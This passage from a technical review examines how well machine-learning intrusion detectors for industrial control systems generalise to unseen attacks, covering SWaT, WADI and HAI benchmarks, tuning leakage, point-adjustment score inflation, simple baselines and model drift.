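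In a second experiment, Kus and colleagues trained each detector on normal packets and a single attack or category, then tested it on all the others. Most detection rates were low, but the exceptions explain the successes in the first experiment. A random forest trained on simple false readings detected 55.0% of the complex ones, almost the same as the 55.8% it detected after training on every category except the complex one, so the other five categories had evidently added almost nothing to its detection of complex false readings. Among the parameter commands, training on one attack mainly helped to detect the attack next to it in the list, often because both changed the same value, such as a setpoint.

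Detection could also transfer in only one direction. A random forest trained on the plausible false pressures also detected many of the implausible ones, but training on the implausible ones did not help it detect the plausible ones. If developers can collect only a few examples of attacks, subtle ones may be more useful than extreme ones, although this is a single case from a very small plant.

Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors had mostly learned signatures of particular attacks. The detector that was most accurate on known attacks was not the best on new ones. The support vector machine did worse than the random forest overall, but it detected 8 to 20 percentage points more attacks than the other two detectors when state command, parameter command or denial-of-service attacks were left out of training.

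Wolsing and colleagues used the same recording to measure how many examples such detectors need. With all 48,049 attack samples available for training, a random forest detected 98.7% of the test attack samples. With 5,000, it detected about 44%, even though those 5,000 came from the same kinds of attack. Detection rose almost in proportion to the number of examples, which they interpret as a sign that the model was memorising. The smaller share of attack samples in training may also have biased the model towards classifying everything as normal.

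The number of samples the random forest needed depended heavily on the attack. It needed only three of an attack that used an otherwise unused function code, but its detection rate for an attack that falsified sensor readings was still rising after hundreds of samples.

### Training only on normal operation

Detectors trained only on normal data learn something different, so these experiments do not show that such detectors would fail in the same way. Suppose a tank's normal level is between 500 and 800 mm, and every attack in the training data reports a level above 1,000 mm. A classifier with a boundary at 900 mm would separate the two groups perfectly, but it would also classify a falsified level of 100 mm as normal. A detector that learned only the normal range would flag that reading. Neither would detect a false level of 650 mm without comparing it with other measurements, such as the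 flows in and out.

Raman and colleagues' supervised network caught nearly all known attacks on SWaT but missed new ones, so they also tried four methods that need no attack examples. False alarms made up 34.87% of all alarms for nearest neighbours, 48.71% for an isolation forest, 56.32% for a one-class support vector machine and 64.21% for PCA.

They concluded that such methods can detect new attacks but raise an unacceptable number of false alarms. The figures support the claim about false alarms better than the claim about detection, because they do not include detection rates. They also understate the false-alarm problem for an ordinary plant, where attacks are far rarer than in the SWaT recording.

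Raman and colleagues used a small forecasting network for each flow meter and level sensor, and these networks raised no false alarms. But each network uses data from only one sensor, so it cannot check that sensor against the others. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors miss stealthy attacks for this reason, and that the detectors work only for continuous readings, not for on-off devices.

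Counts of whole attacks show more clearly what training on normal data alone can do. Nijsse and colleagues used normal data to find invariants for SWaT, such as the relation between a tank's level and its flows. They fixed the general form of these relations in advance, so the method uses some knowledge of physics. They also cite Cho and colleagues' audit of similar invariants. In 2024, Pinto reported results for a recurrent variational autoencoder. The table also includes the sensor-and-actuator model of Koistinen and colleagues.

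| Detector | Whole attacks detected on SWaT |
|---|---|
| Five invariants (Nijsse and colleagues) | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| Nine invariants (Nijsse and colleagues) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Invariants in the audit by Cho and colleagues | 13 to 16 of 36 (36 to 44%) |
| Graph model (Koistinen and colleagues) | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| Recurrent variational autoencoder (Pinto) | 23 of 26 (88%) |

These results cannot be used to rank the detectors, because the totals and false-alarm rates differ. Koistinen and colleagues, for instance, limited false alarms to one normal sample in 1,000. Every detector caught some attacks without training on any, but none caught them all. Nijsse and colleagues detected eight more attacks after adding four invariants, so coverage depends strongly on which relations a detector checks. According to their account of the audit, the missed attacks affected stages without suitable meters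 or changed the readings by no more than the usual noise.

Blakely tested new attacks more directly by adding nine kinds of artificial disturbance to normal records and training the detectors only on the undisturbed records. The nine patterns came from an analysis of how control of the plant could fail, and seven of them fitted the simulated chemical process. At the severity level that Blakely emphasises, the altered readings are often far from a sensor's usual values but stay within its allowed range, so a simple limit alarm would not react. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the older statistical methods detected every disturbed sample for six of the seven patterns, while neural detectors reached 89% or more on only two. Detection was lower and less consistent on data from a real sodium loop, but the simulation shows that a detector can recognise a varied set of attacks without having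 seen them.

A detector trained only on normal data also needs enough of it. Wolsing and colleagues gradually shortened the training recordings for four such detectors. On SWaT and the simulated network BATADAL, about half of the data was enough for nearly the best results. On WADI, performance often fell quickly as the recordings got shorter, and two detectors might have improved with more data than the dataset contains. The sudden drops suggest that a single event missing from the training data can matter more than the total number of hours recorded.

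### How attack knowledge returns through tuning

A detector that never trains on attacks can still be tuned on them. Researchers have to choose its threshold and its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the length of the time window. If they try many settings on a recording with labelled attacks and keep the one with the highest F1, they have used those attacks to build the detector, so the attacks are no longer unseen.

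The tank with the cumulative-sum test shows how this can go wrong. Suppose every recorded attack causes a residual of at least 12 mm a minute. An allowance of 8 mm would catch all of them and raise fewer false alarms than an allowance of 3 mm, so it would get the better score. But it would never detect a new attack with a residual of 7.8 mm, which the 3 mm allowance caught in the fifth minute.

Wolsing and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by trying up to 10,000 random combinations of settings on SWaT, WADI and BATADAL for each of four published detectors that train only on normal data. The simplest, MinMax, raises an alarm when a reading leaves its recorded range by more than a set margin. Its median F1 on SWaT was 0.80 and its best was 0.82, so almost any reasonable setting would work. TABOR combines range checks with learned models of each sensor's timing and of how sensors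 and actuators depend on each other. Its best F1 was 0.79, close to MinMax's, but its median was only 0.15. An operator without attack data would have little chance of finding good settings, partly because the best value of one setting depends on another.

Published figures can therefore be either typical or exceptional. MinMax's developers, who said they did not optimise its settings, reported an F1 of 0.78 on SWaT, slightly below the median Wolsing and colleagues found. Invariant, a detector that searches normal data for relations that always hold, had a published detection rate of 47% on WADI, but its median over random settings was 20%. Wolsing and colleagues infer that its developers tuned it, and note that another team struggled to find settings that reproduced the published result.

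Borrowing a detector's settings from a testbed with recorded attacks does not reliably solve the problem. Wolsing and colleagues took each detector's ten best combinations of settings on one dataset and applied them to the others. On average, F1 was 0.18 below the best achievable value and no better than with random settings. Some borrowed settings did beat random ones. Invariant's settings from SWaT gave a median F1 of 0.35 on WADI, compared with 0.25 for random settings. TABOR's settings from WADI gave 0.23 on SWaT, slightly better than 0.15 but far below 0.79.

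Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, had the same difficulty while building a detector that sorts continuous readings into a few labelled ranges. Even with a benchmark's attack labels, which they point out no operator would have, the best way to choose the ranges depended on the performance measure. They then tried a large language model, hoping to avoid settings altogether. Monitoring all of SWaT at once required more than the 96 GB of graphics memory they had. On individual stages, the model raised alarms almost constantly, except in one stage with little variation. The memory limit restricted which models they could run, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

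Researchers can set a detector's threshold without attack data. *PhaseNet++* (2026) describes a SWaT detector whose threshold is the 99th percentile of scores on held-out data, chosen to avoid adjusting it later with attack labels. But developers can still choose the other hyperparameters by comparing results on the attacks used for testing. According to the review *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), most evaluations use only one split of one dataset.

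A stricter test would extend the leave-one-out method of Kus and colleagues to tuning. Researchers would choose every setting without using one kind of attack, then test the detector on that kind, and repeat this for each of the other kinds. Wolsing and colleagues suggest that operators might tune a detector with a few reference attacks, but say it is not yet known whether the settings would work for other attacks.

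### When simple methods are enough

Sobonski and Roedig (2024), in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, were more optimistic, finding that their detectors did not need many attack examples. They modelled an autoclave, a pressurised heating vessel, and possible attacks on it, then compared an autoencoder with simpler methods such as clustering and support vector machines. The simpler methods performed very well.

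Sobonski and Roedig's result conflicts less with the gas-pipeline experiments than it may seem to, because it concerns how many examples a detector needs, whereas Kus and colleagues removed entire kinds of attack. Wolsing and colleagues' random forest also needed only three examples when an attack was obvious enough. An autoclave typically repeats a fixed programme of heating, holding and cooling, which may make departures easier to recognise than in a plant whose demand changes all day. The autoclave was also simulated, and may vary less from run to run than a physical autoclave.

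Other work supports using simple methods. In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) proposed small convolutional networks and autoencoders because earlier detectors missed many attacks, raised too many false alarms or suited only one system. Wolsing (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* that the field's preference for complex methods has little justification. MinMax, for example, has only two settings to choose, and its typical F1 on SWaT was higher than TABOR's best. However, it cannot detect an attack that keeps every reading within the recorded range.

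Sobonski and Roedig identified changing environmental conditions as the significant challenge. Lenz and colleagues saw a similar effect in the timing of network messages in a simulated plant. When they disturbed a wireless connection, the average interval between messages stayed at about 46 milliseconds, but the standard deviation of the intervals rose from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. A detector trained on the undisturbed timing could mistake this extra variation for an attack.

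Suppose an autoclave takes 20 minutes to heat in a warm room and 24 in a cold one. A detector trained only on warm days would raise false alarms all winter. One trained on the whole year would accept both times, so it would miss an attack that lengthened heating on a warm day to 23 minutes. A record of the room temperature would help distinguish this attack from a normal run on a cold day, but more examples of attacks would not.

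## How far can published benchmark scores be trusted?

Published scores show that detectors can catch many attacks staged on testbeds, but they are a poor guide to which detector is better or how well a detector would work in a plant. Some of the highest scores depend on a scoring rule under which random alarms get a nearly perfect score. Most of the others come from tests on the same few dozen attacks, many of which simple range checks also catch.

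### What the public recordings contain

Three recordings from physical testbeds supply much of the evidence on process data.

| Recording | Normal days | Days with attacks | Channels | Attacks | Share of test samples under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 7 | 4 | 51 | 41 (many studies count 36) | 12% |
| WADI | 14 | 2 | 123 | 15 | 6% |
| HAI 21.03 | 11 | 5 | 79 | 50 | 2% |

The lengths, channels and attack counts for the two water testbeds come from *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* and *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, both by the testbeds' owner, the Singapore University of Technology and Design. For HAI 21.03, the second release of HAI, Shin, Lee and colleagues added channels and attacks after feedback from users (*Two ICS Security Datasets and Anomaly Detection Contest*, 2021). The simulated BATADAL recording has only one reading an hour. BATADAL's organisers released two training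 sets, the second with seven attacks, and kept back a test set for the competition.

Goh, Adepu and colleagues started the plant empty when they recorded SWaT, so the first hours of its normal data show the plant filling up. In December 2019, SUTD removed unstable periods from WADI's normal data and corrected the dates in its list of attacks, so two papers reporting scores on WADI may have used different versions of the data.

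Many of the SWaT attacks are easy to spot. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) inspected the recording and found readings that went far outside their normal range, stayed constant for too long or changed abruptly. As of April 2022, they had also found 70 detectors trained on normal data with results on SWaT, WADI or HAI, and 63 of these used SWaT.

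None of those detectors needed to train on the SWaT attacks, but their designers could study the list of attacks and read which ones earlier detectors had missed. Designers can therefore already know about an attack that their detector was never trained on.

Reusing a benchmark can also inflate the best score by chance. Suppose 63 detectors each have a 70% chance of catching any given attack, independently of one another. On average, the best of them would catch about 31 of SWaT's 36 attacks, or 86%. Its developers might publish that figure in good faith, but the detector's chance of catching a new attack would still be 70%.

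### How point adjustment inflates scores

Point adjustment is a scoring rule that counts every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The rationale is that one alarm is enough to make an operator investigate. The rule doesn't adjust false alarms, so a single lucky alarm can add hundreds of correct detections, while a false alarm counts as only one error.

Suppose a recording has 4,400 normal samples and one continuous attack of 600 samples, and a detector flags 1% of all samples at random. The detector has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰) of flagging at least one attack sample. The table shows the expected result without adjustment, and the result with adjustment when the detector flags at least one attack sample.

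| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack samples counted as detected | 6 | 600 |
| Normal samples flagged | 44 | 44 |
| Precision | 12% | 93% |
| Detection rate (samples) | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The effect depends on how long the attacks are. If the same 600 samples were split into 60 attacks of ten samples each, the detector would hit only about one attack in ten, and its adjusted F1 would be about 0.16.

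*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on real recordings. It compared seven published detectors with three crude baselines: random scores, the size of the rescaled readings, and scores from an untrained neural network with random weights. The table gives F1 for the baselines and three of the detectors.

| Method | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
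|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| Size of the readings | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.353 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.417 | 0.223 |
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.429 | 0.232 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.57 |

With adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on both recordings. Without it, random scores did about as well as flagging every sample, which on WADI gives a precision of 5.77% and an F1 of 0.109. Among the trained detectors, only USAD and GDN beat the untrained network on SWaT without adjustment, USAD by just 0.002, and only GDN did on WADI. Even these unadjusted figures are optimistic, because Kim and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best score on the test data.

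Researchers have proposed several replacements for point adjustment. Kim and colleagues suggest crediting a whole attack only if the detector flags more than K% of its samples, then averaging the result over all values of K. On SWaT, this gave 0.88 for a trained autoencoder and 0.41 for random scores. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) counts each attack as a single event, whatever its length. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score, which combines precision over samples with the share of whole attacks detected. In the example above, precision would stay at 12% and the composite score would be about 0.21. Other papers, including *PaAno* (2026), have dropped point adjustment completely.

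The replacement measures work better, but some are still open to abuse. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them with random detectors on six benchmarks, none from an industrial plant. With a single random run, each measure gave misleadingly high scores on at most a small share of the recordings. But when Lyu kept the best of several random runs, one popular measure, affiliation-F1, became unreliable on a quarter of the recordings after three runs. Measures based on precision and recall remained much more reliable. A developer who tries many settings and reports the best one can get a misleadingly high score in a similar way, even without intending to cheat.

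Subtracting the score expected by chance makes the remaining figures easier to read. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) takes this correction from research on clustering:

corrected score = (score − random score) / (maximum score − random score)

F1 scores can be rescaled so that a random detector gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. On SWaT, this changes GDN's unadjusted F1 from 0.81 to 0.76. Its point-adjusted F1 drops from 0.935 to −1.1, because random scores got a higher point-adjusted F1 than GDN did.

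### When simple rules match complex models

A fair counting rule does not help much if the attacks are easy to detect. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) tried to solve some benchmarks with one line of code, typically a threshold on the change between consecutive readings. This worked for 316 of the 367 series (86.1%) in a widely used benchmark from Yahoo. The one-liners are not usable detectors, because Wu and Keogh searched for suitable constants for each series separately, but they show that a complex model's success on these data is weak evidence of its abilities.

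Wu and Keogh found three other flaws. Some recordings contain too many anomalies, with more than half of the test data labelled abnormal. Others have doubtful labels. A record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved the label just as much. Anomalies also often come near the end of a recording, so a detector that always flags the last sample has a good chance of being right.

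Wu and Keogh examined benchmarks from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a set of computer servers rather than industrial testbeds, but industrial datasets share some of the flaws. Attacks cover 12% of SWaT's test samples, far more than any plant operator would expect. SWaT's labels also end when the attack ends, although the process may take much longer to recover, so a detector that correctly reports the lingering disturbance is scored as raising a false alarm. Wu and Keogh would prefer one anomaly per test recording. That would be expensive on a physical testbed, which would have to run normally for days for each attack.

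Wolsing and colleagues built four deliberately simple detectors to see whether SWaT and similar recordings are also too easy. Each detector learns a lower and upper limit for every channel from normal data, then widens the range by half its width on each side.

- MinMax checks the reading itself.
- Gradient checks how fast the reading changes.
- Steadytime checks how long a channel keeps the same value.
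- Histogram checks how often each value occurs within a time window.

Together, the four checks caught 27 of SWaT's 36 attacks. Twelve complex detectors with published results for each attack caught between 13 and 32, and 25 on average. The simple checks caught every attack that all twelve caught. Wolsing and colleagues then compared the checks with three complex detectors on four recordings, including one from WDT, another water distribution testbed. The three were TABOR, a neural forecaster called Seq2SeqNN, and PASAD, which looks for departures from a sensor's recurring patterns. The table shows whole attacks detected, with F1 over samples in brackets.

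| Recording | Attacks | Four simple checks | Seq2SeqNN | TABOR | PASAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 36 | 27 (0.78) | 26 (0.17) | 24 (0.82) | 16 (0.45) |
| WADI | 14 | 9 (0.50) | 8 (0.22) | 4 (0.27) | 2 (0.07) |
| WDT | 51 | 11 (0.32) | 2 (0.02) | 9 (0.26) | 6 (0.20) |
| HAI | 50 | 43 (0.55) | 2 (0.07) | 35 (0.04) | 2 (0.02) |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the simple checks. Wolsing and colleagues designed them after looking at typical attacks in the public recordings. On SWaT, they also left out seven channels that no longer followed their training patterns, which an operator could not have known in advance. The complex detectors need careful tuning, so moving them to new plants may have lowered their scores. The HAI result is harder to dismiss, because the simple checks caught 86% of the attacks there without any adjustment, even though the process is completely different.

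Wolsing and colleagues leave open whether simple checks do well because they are good or because the recorded attacks are too easy, so the results don't establish that such checks are enough for a real plant. Some real attacks may be just as crude. Wolsing and colleagues cite a reported attack on a Florida water plant in which someone raised the sodium hydroxide setting about a hundredfold. But attacks that stay within the usual ranges and rates of change would escape most of these checks, and the public recordings contain too few such attacks to show whether complex models detect them better.

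### What recent unadjusted scores look like

Recent scores on process data without point adjustment are much lower than the figures above 0.9 that were once common. *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches* (Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek, 2026) compared five neural networks on six datasets. The table shows the best F1 for each dataset except the sixth, which was used for a different task, identifying attacks by hacktivists.

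| Dataset | Type of data | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | process data | 0.509 |
| BATADAL | simulated process data | 0.620 |
| BoT-IoT | network traffic | about 1.000 |
| MEDSEC | network traffic | about 1.000 |
| MSCAD | network traffic | 0.999 |

The best network on SWaT had an accuracy of 94% but an F1 of only 0.509. The accuracy is much higher because it counts every normal sample that raises no alarm as a success. Together, the two figures imply that attacks made up less than 8% of the test samples, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of at least 92%.

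The near-perfect network scores have the opposite problem, since the same calculation implies that attacks made up more than 90% of the test samples in BoT-IoT and MEDSEC and nearly 80% in MSCAD. A detector that flagged every sample would get an F1 above 0.95 on the first two and about 0.88 on the third. For BoT-IoT and MEDSEC, Gümüş and colleagues also split the samples at random, so the same attacks could appear in both training and test data. These scores provide almost no evidence of how well a detector would catch an unseen attack on a physical process.

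The SWaT score of 0.509 is not directly comparable with GDN's 0.81 either. Gümüş and colleagues tested on the last 15% of the data and set the autoencoder's threshold on separate validation data, whereas Kim and colleagues used the entire test recording and the most favourable threshold.

Shi and colleagues also evaluated five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI without point adjustment. On HAI, all five had an AUC between 0.84 and 0.91. Even with thresholds chosen from the labelled test data, they detected only 52% to 72% of the attack samples at a false-positive rate of 1%. On WADI, the AUC ranged from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.80. Changes in normal operation after training explain part of the weakness on SWaT and WADI.

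### What a pooled score hides

Most published scores pool the samples from all attacks into one number, which can hide attacks that the detector misses. When Shi and colleagues evaluated GDN on HAI, the pooled AUC was 0.89, but the AUCs for the 50 individual attack intervals ranged from 0.25 to almost 1.00. An AUC of 0.25 means that the detector usually gave samples from that attack lower anomaly scores than normal samples, so any threshold that caught much of the attack would also have flagged most normal samples.

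The pooled AUC is an average in which each attack counts in proportion to its length:

pooled AUC = Σ (samples in attack k / all attack samples) × AUC of attack k

Long attacks therefore dominate the score. One SWaT attack lasted ten hours and accounts for about two-thirds of all the attack samples. A detector that flagged every sample of this attack and nothing else would have an F1 of about 0.79, even though it missed the other 35 attacks. The four simple checks of Wolsing and colleagues had an F1 of 0.78 but caught 27 of the 36 attacks.

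The same attack can determine whether a proposed change appears to improve detection. Shi and colleagues ranked each GDN score against the scores from an earlier 12-hour window, so that slow changes in the plant would cause fewer alarms. The window gradually filled with attack data during the ten-hour attack, and the ranking lowered the AUC on SWaT by 0.222. When they left that attack out of the evaluation, the ranking raised the AUC by 0.028.

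F1 also penalises detectors that raise short alarms. Gradient caught 25 of the SWaT attacks, more than any of the other simple checks, but its F1 was 0.01. It reacts when a reading jumps at the start or end of an attack and raises no alarm in between, which might suit an operator. Counting whole attacks, on the other hand, does not penalise false alarms. TABOR caught 35 of the 50 attacks on HAI, but its alarms covered so much normal operation that its precision was 2%.

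Scores can differ just as sharply between other measures. In an experiment by Lenz and colleagues, one way of sorting readings into ranges scored 0.00 on F1 but 0.66 on a measure that credits partial overlap and puts most weight on precision.

### What a score should state

For a score to be useful, researchers should choose a maximum false-positive rate, set the threshold on normal data to meet it, and report the rate measured on the test recording, which can differ considerably. Shi and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same GDN residuals on HAI, with both thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. One detected 72.1% of attack samples, but its measured false-positive rate was 2.19%, more than four times the target. The other detected 38.4%, with a false-positive rate of 0.51%. A table showing only detection rates would make the first look far better and hide its excess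 false positives.

Results should list each attack, whether the detector caught it and how long that took. Wu and Keogh give the example of a weakening pump that spoils one batch a day for ten days. A detector that notices on the first day saves ten batches and one that notices on the last day saves one, but both have detected one anomaly out of ten. A list also shows how little evidence there is. Even if the SWaT attacks were a random sample of possible attacks, catching 27 of 36 would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 59% to 86%, so catching two or three more attacks than another detector is very weak evidence of being better.

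Every comparison also needs a simple baseline, such as MinMax or Kim and colleagues' untrained network, run on the same channels and time period. Leaving out troublesome channels or the plant's first day can raise any detector's score, and running a baseline on the same cleaned data shows how much of the score comes from the cleaning.

Researchers should choose the threshold and all other settings without looking at the test attacks, and state how many combinations they tried. Withholding the test labels, as BATADAL's organisers did, prevents tuning on the test attacks more reliably than trusting researchers to avoid it. But this protection ends once the organisers publish the labels, because later detectors can be designed around them.

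## How does a learned model come to differ from the plant?

A learned model can differ from the plant because its training data omits some of the plant's behaviour, or because the plant, its incoming materials or the data collection later changes. This difference in behaviour, called the fidelity gap, causes false alarms and can hide attacks. Retraining on recent data sometimes narrows the gap, but it can also make the detector accept an attack as normal.

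### Behaviour missing from the record

A well-controlled plant uses only part of its range, so its records contain little about how it would respond outside that part. Suppose the tank from the earlier examples also has an emergency drain, and its level in millimetres changes each minute according to

y(t+1) = y(t) + 27.8 u(t) − d v(t)

where u(t) is 1 when the inlet is open and 0 when it is closed, and v(t) does the same for the drain. If the drain stayed closed throughout the recording, v(t) is always 0, and d = 5 fits the record exactly as well as d = 50. Another year of the same data would not help. When an operator finally opens the drain, the detector has no basis for judging whether a fall of 50 mm a minute is right.

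Control engineers call the variety that an input needs persistency of excitation. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order k if no fixed weights a₁ to aₖ, other than all zeros, satisfy

a₁u(t) + a₂u(t+1) + … + aₖu(t+k−1) = 0

at every point in the record. Put differently, the matrix whose columns are the successive runs of k inputs must have full row rank. The table applies the definition to a single valve.

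| Valve commands | Relation that always holds | Highest order |
|---|---|---|
| Always closed: 0, 0, 0, 0, … | u(t) = 0 | 0 |
| Always open: 1, 1, 1, 1, … | u(t+1) = u(t) | 1 |
| Alternating: 0, 1, 0, 1, … | u(t+2) = u(t) | 2 |
| Irregular: 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | none among three successive commands | 3 |

Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, proved how much variety in the input is enough for a linear system that is controllable, meaning that its inputs can steer it from any state to any other. If the system has n state variables and the input is persistently exciting of order L + n, every stretch of L inputs and outputs that the system could produce is a weighted sum of stretches already in the record. Without its drain, the tank has one state variable, its level, and its law links two successive readings, so n = 1, L = 2, and order 3 is enough. Without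 noise, the five irregular commands in the table would be enough to determine the tank's law, but a year of data with the inlet closed would not.

*A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025) proved the converse, that for any input with less variety than this, some controllable system's behaviour cannot be fully recovered from the record. A particular system may still be recoverable from such an input. For systems with a single input, *On the persistency of excitation* (Markovsky, Prieto-Araujo and Dörfler) showed that order L is enough for almost all starting conditions, and that the extra n covers the few exceptions.

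Markovsky and colleagues also describe a test for the record itself. The matrix of all stretches of L inputs and outputs should have rank mL + n, where m is the number of inputs. For the tank, this is 3. If the inlet stays closed and the level never changes, the rank is only 1, because the record satisfies two extra relations, that the inlet is closed now and that it is closed a minute later. A detector that learned these relations would raise an alarm the first time anyone opened the valve. To run the test, the analyst needs to know n, which is hard to determine for a refinery, though easy for a tank.

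Feedback control creates a less obvious gap between model and plant. Suppose a controller measures how far a tank's level is below its setpoint, e(t), and always sets the inflow to u(t) = 0.5 e(t). Each unit of inflow reduces the shortfall by 0.4, so e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.4 u(t). But the equation e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t), in which the inflow has no effect, fits the recorded data just as well. The two models disagree only when something other than the controller sets the inflow, as happens in some attacks. Durand Solis (2025), in a thesis on models identified from routine operating data, notes that such data often vary too little because of operating constraints and feedback.

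*Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues, 2020) proves that several short recordings can together provide enough variety, even if none does alone. Start-ups, maintenance tests and manual operation could therefore all help fill the gaps. However, few operators would open an emergency drain on a running plant just to collect data. The theorems also describe the easy case of a linear system without noise. In a real plant, a pump may respond differently at high pressure than at low pressure, so a record of it running only at low pressure is incomplete even if it switched on and off many times.

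Ahmed and colleagues point out that the public SWaT dataset, for example, does not cover the behaviour of backup devices such as pumps P102, P302 and P402. A backup pump stays off until the main pump stops unexpectedly, and then the PLC switches it on at once. Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa (2020), in *DAICS*, found that P102 has only one state in the training data but takes a second one during normal operation in the test data. A detector trained only on data in which P102 is off would raise an alarm when the pump switched on, even though the backup system was working correctly.

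Abdelaty and colleagues could not predict such rarely used devices well, so their detector, DAICS, stores every combination of actuator states in the normal record and flags any other. SWaT's 26 actuators appear in only 146 combinations, although they could form about 67 million even with just two states each. Most of those would not make sense in operation, but a week of data is unlikely to include every combination that makes sense.

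### When the plant changes

Drift is a lasting change in a plant's normal behaviour that occurs after the training data were recorded. Raman and colleagues describe two cases from SWaT. Their detector, AICrit, had learned from data recorded in 2015, and both cases caused it to raise false alarms during an event in 2020.

In one case, wear slowed a valve. MV101, the motorised valve at the inlet of the first tank, took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close fully in the 2015 data and 12 to 15 seconds five years later. AICrit had learned how the valve's state relates to the flow behind it, so each slow movement looked like a mismatch between the two. The valve still worked, and an operator might not have noticed the extra few seconds.

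The other case was a change in how people ran the plant. In 2015 the level in tank T401 stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm, but during the 2020 event it ranged from 250 to 1,000 mm. Raman and colleagues explain that operators can change such ranges in manual mode, for instance because of demand or maintenance. Ahmed and colleagues add that a plant may change its setpoints to save power.

Normal behaviour can change much faster than this. Abdelaty and colleagues found that one of SWaT's water-quality sensors, AIT201, read 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the seven days of training data and 168 to 267 in the four days of test data. In WADI, the upper end of one flow meter's range rose from 2.3 cubic metres an hour in the training data to 3.3 in the test data.

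Raman and colleagues recommend an automatic trigger for retraining when new data differ notably from old data. They compared T401's levels in 2015 and 2020 with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and got a p-value of 0. But with hundreds of thousands of readings, even a trivial difference gives a p-value near 0, especially as the test assumes independent readings. A useful trigger would have to measure the size of the change and have some way to exclude attacks, which also change the distribution.

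Some researchers have instead left out channels whose distributions differ between training and test data. Kravchik and Shabtai, cited by Ahmed and colleagues, credit this step with much of their low false-alarm rate. Leaving out these channels also leaves the omitted devices unmonitored.

### When the inputs or the data collection change

A model can become wrong even if no equipment or setting in the plant has changed. Ahmed and colleagues built a model of a pH sensor that closely matched its training data. On the live plant, the residuals were distributed completely differently, mainly because the incoming water had a different pH. A model of a tank's level would not have had this problem, since a tank fills the same way with clean or dirty water. To predict the pH correctly, a model would need a measurement of the incoming water and training data in which that measurement varied.

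Another problem was that the server distributing SWaT's readings did not sample at a constant rate, because its load varied. Detectors trained on evenly spaced data therefore did not perform as expected. Suppose a tank's level rises by 27.8 mm a minute, but a busy server delivers the next reading after 90 seconds instead of 60. The level has risen by 41.7 mm, so a detector that assumes one-minute steps computes a residual of 13.9 mm. This exceeds the 10 mm threshold used earlier, although the tank, valve and sensor are all working correctly. With accurate timestamps, the detector could correct for the delay.

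Lost packets, transmission delays and human error also put false values into the historian. Raman and colleagues added a program that discards invalid packets before they reach the detector, and their detector raises an alarm only if a discrepancy lasts longer than a set time. Waiting can make a detector miss attacks, as Abdelaty and colleagues found when they tested DAICS on SWaT. When DAICS reported only alarms that lasted at least 20 seconds, the alarms a technician had to check fell from 6.6 to 0.95 an hour, but the attacks detected fell from 33 to 28 out of 36. With a five-second wait, technicians had 1.96 alarms an hour to check, and DAICS still detected 33 attacks.

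### How much a gap can affect the alarms

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on five detectors and three datasets, SWaT, WADI and HAI. Besides GDN and FuSAGNet, they used TranAD, which reconstructs readings with a transformer, NSIBF, which combines a neural model of the plant with a statistical filter, and GeCo, which automatically derives process models from normal data. They did not retrain the detectors, but took each one's stored residuals and converted them into a common score, the covariance-normalised residual energy:

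e(t) = ½ (r(t) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r(t) − μ)

Here r(t) is the list of p residuals at time t, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the residuals on normal training data. Shi and colleagues call μ and Σ the reference. If later normal residuals have the same mean and covariance, their average energy is p/2. Suppose a detector has two uncorrelated residuals with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 1 mm and 5 mm. A deviation of 5 mm adds 12.5 to the energy in the first residual and 0.5 in the second.

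They then set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the energies on normal training data, so that it would flag 1% of normal samples if nothing changed. On the later normal samples from SWaT, GeCo's threshold flagged 1.3%, while the thresholds for GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF flagged between 78.3% and 80.3%.

A threshold set on training data is usually somewhat too low, but this bias is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 80%. For GDN, the energy of normal samples grew to about 10,000 times its nominal value during the SWaT test recording, which suggests that conditions changed over time. On WADI the energy jumped in a single step, and on HAI it stayed close to the training level. Shi and colleagues did not identify the physical causes. Since GeCo's residuals came from the same plant on the same days, the size of the shift depends on what a model has learned as well as on the plant.

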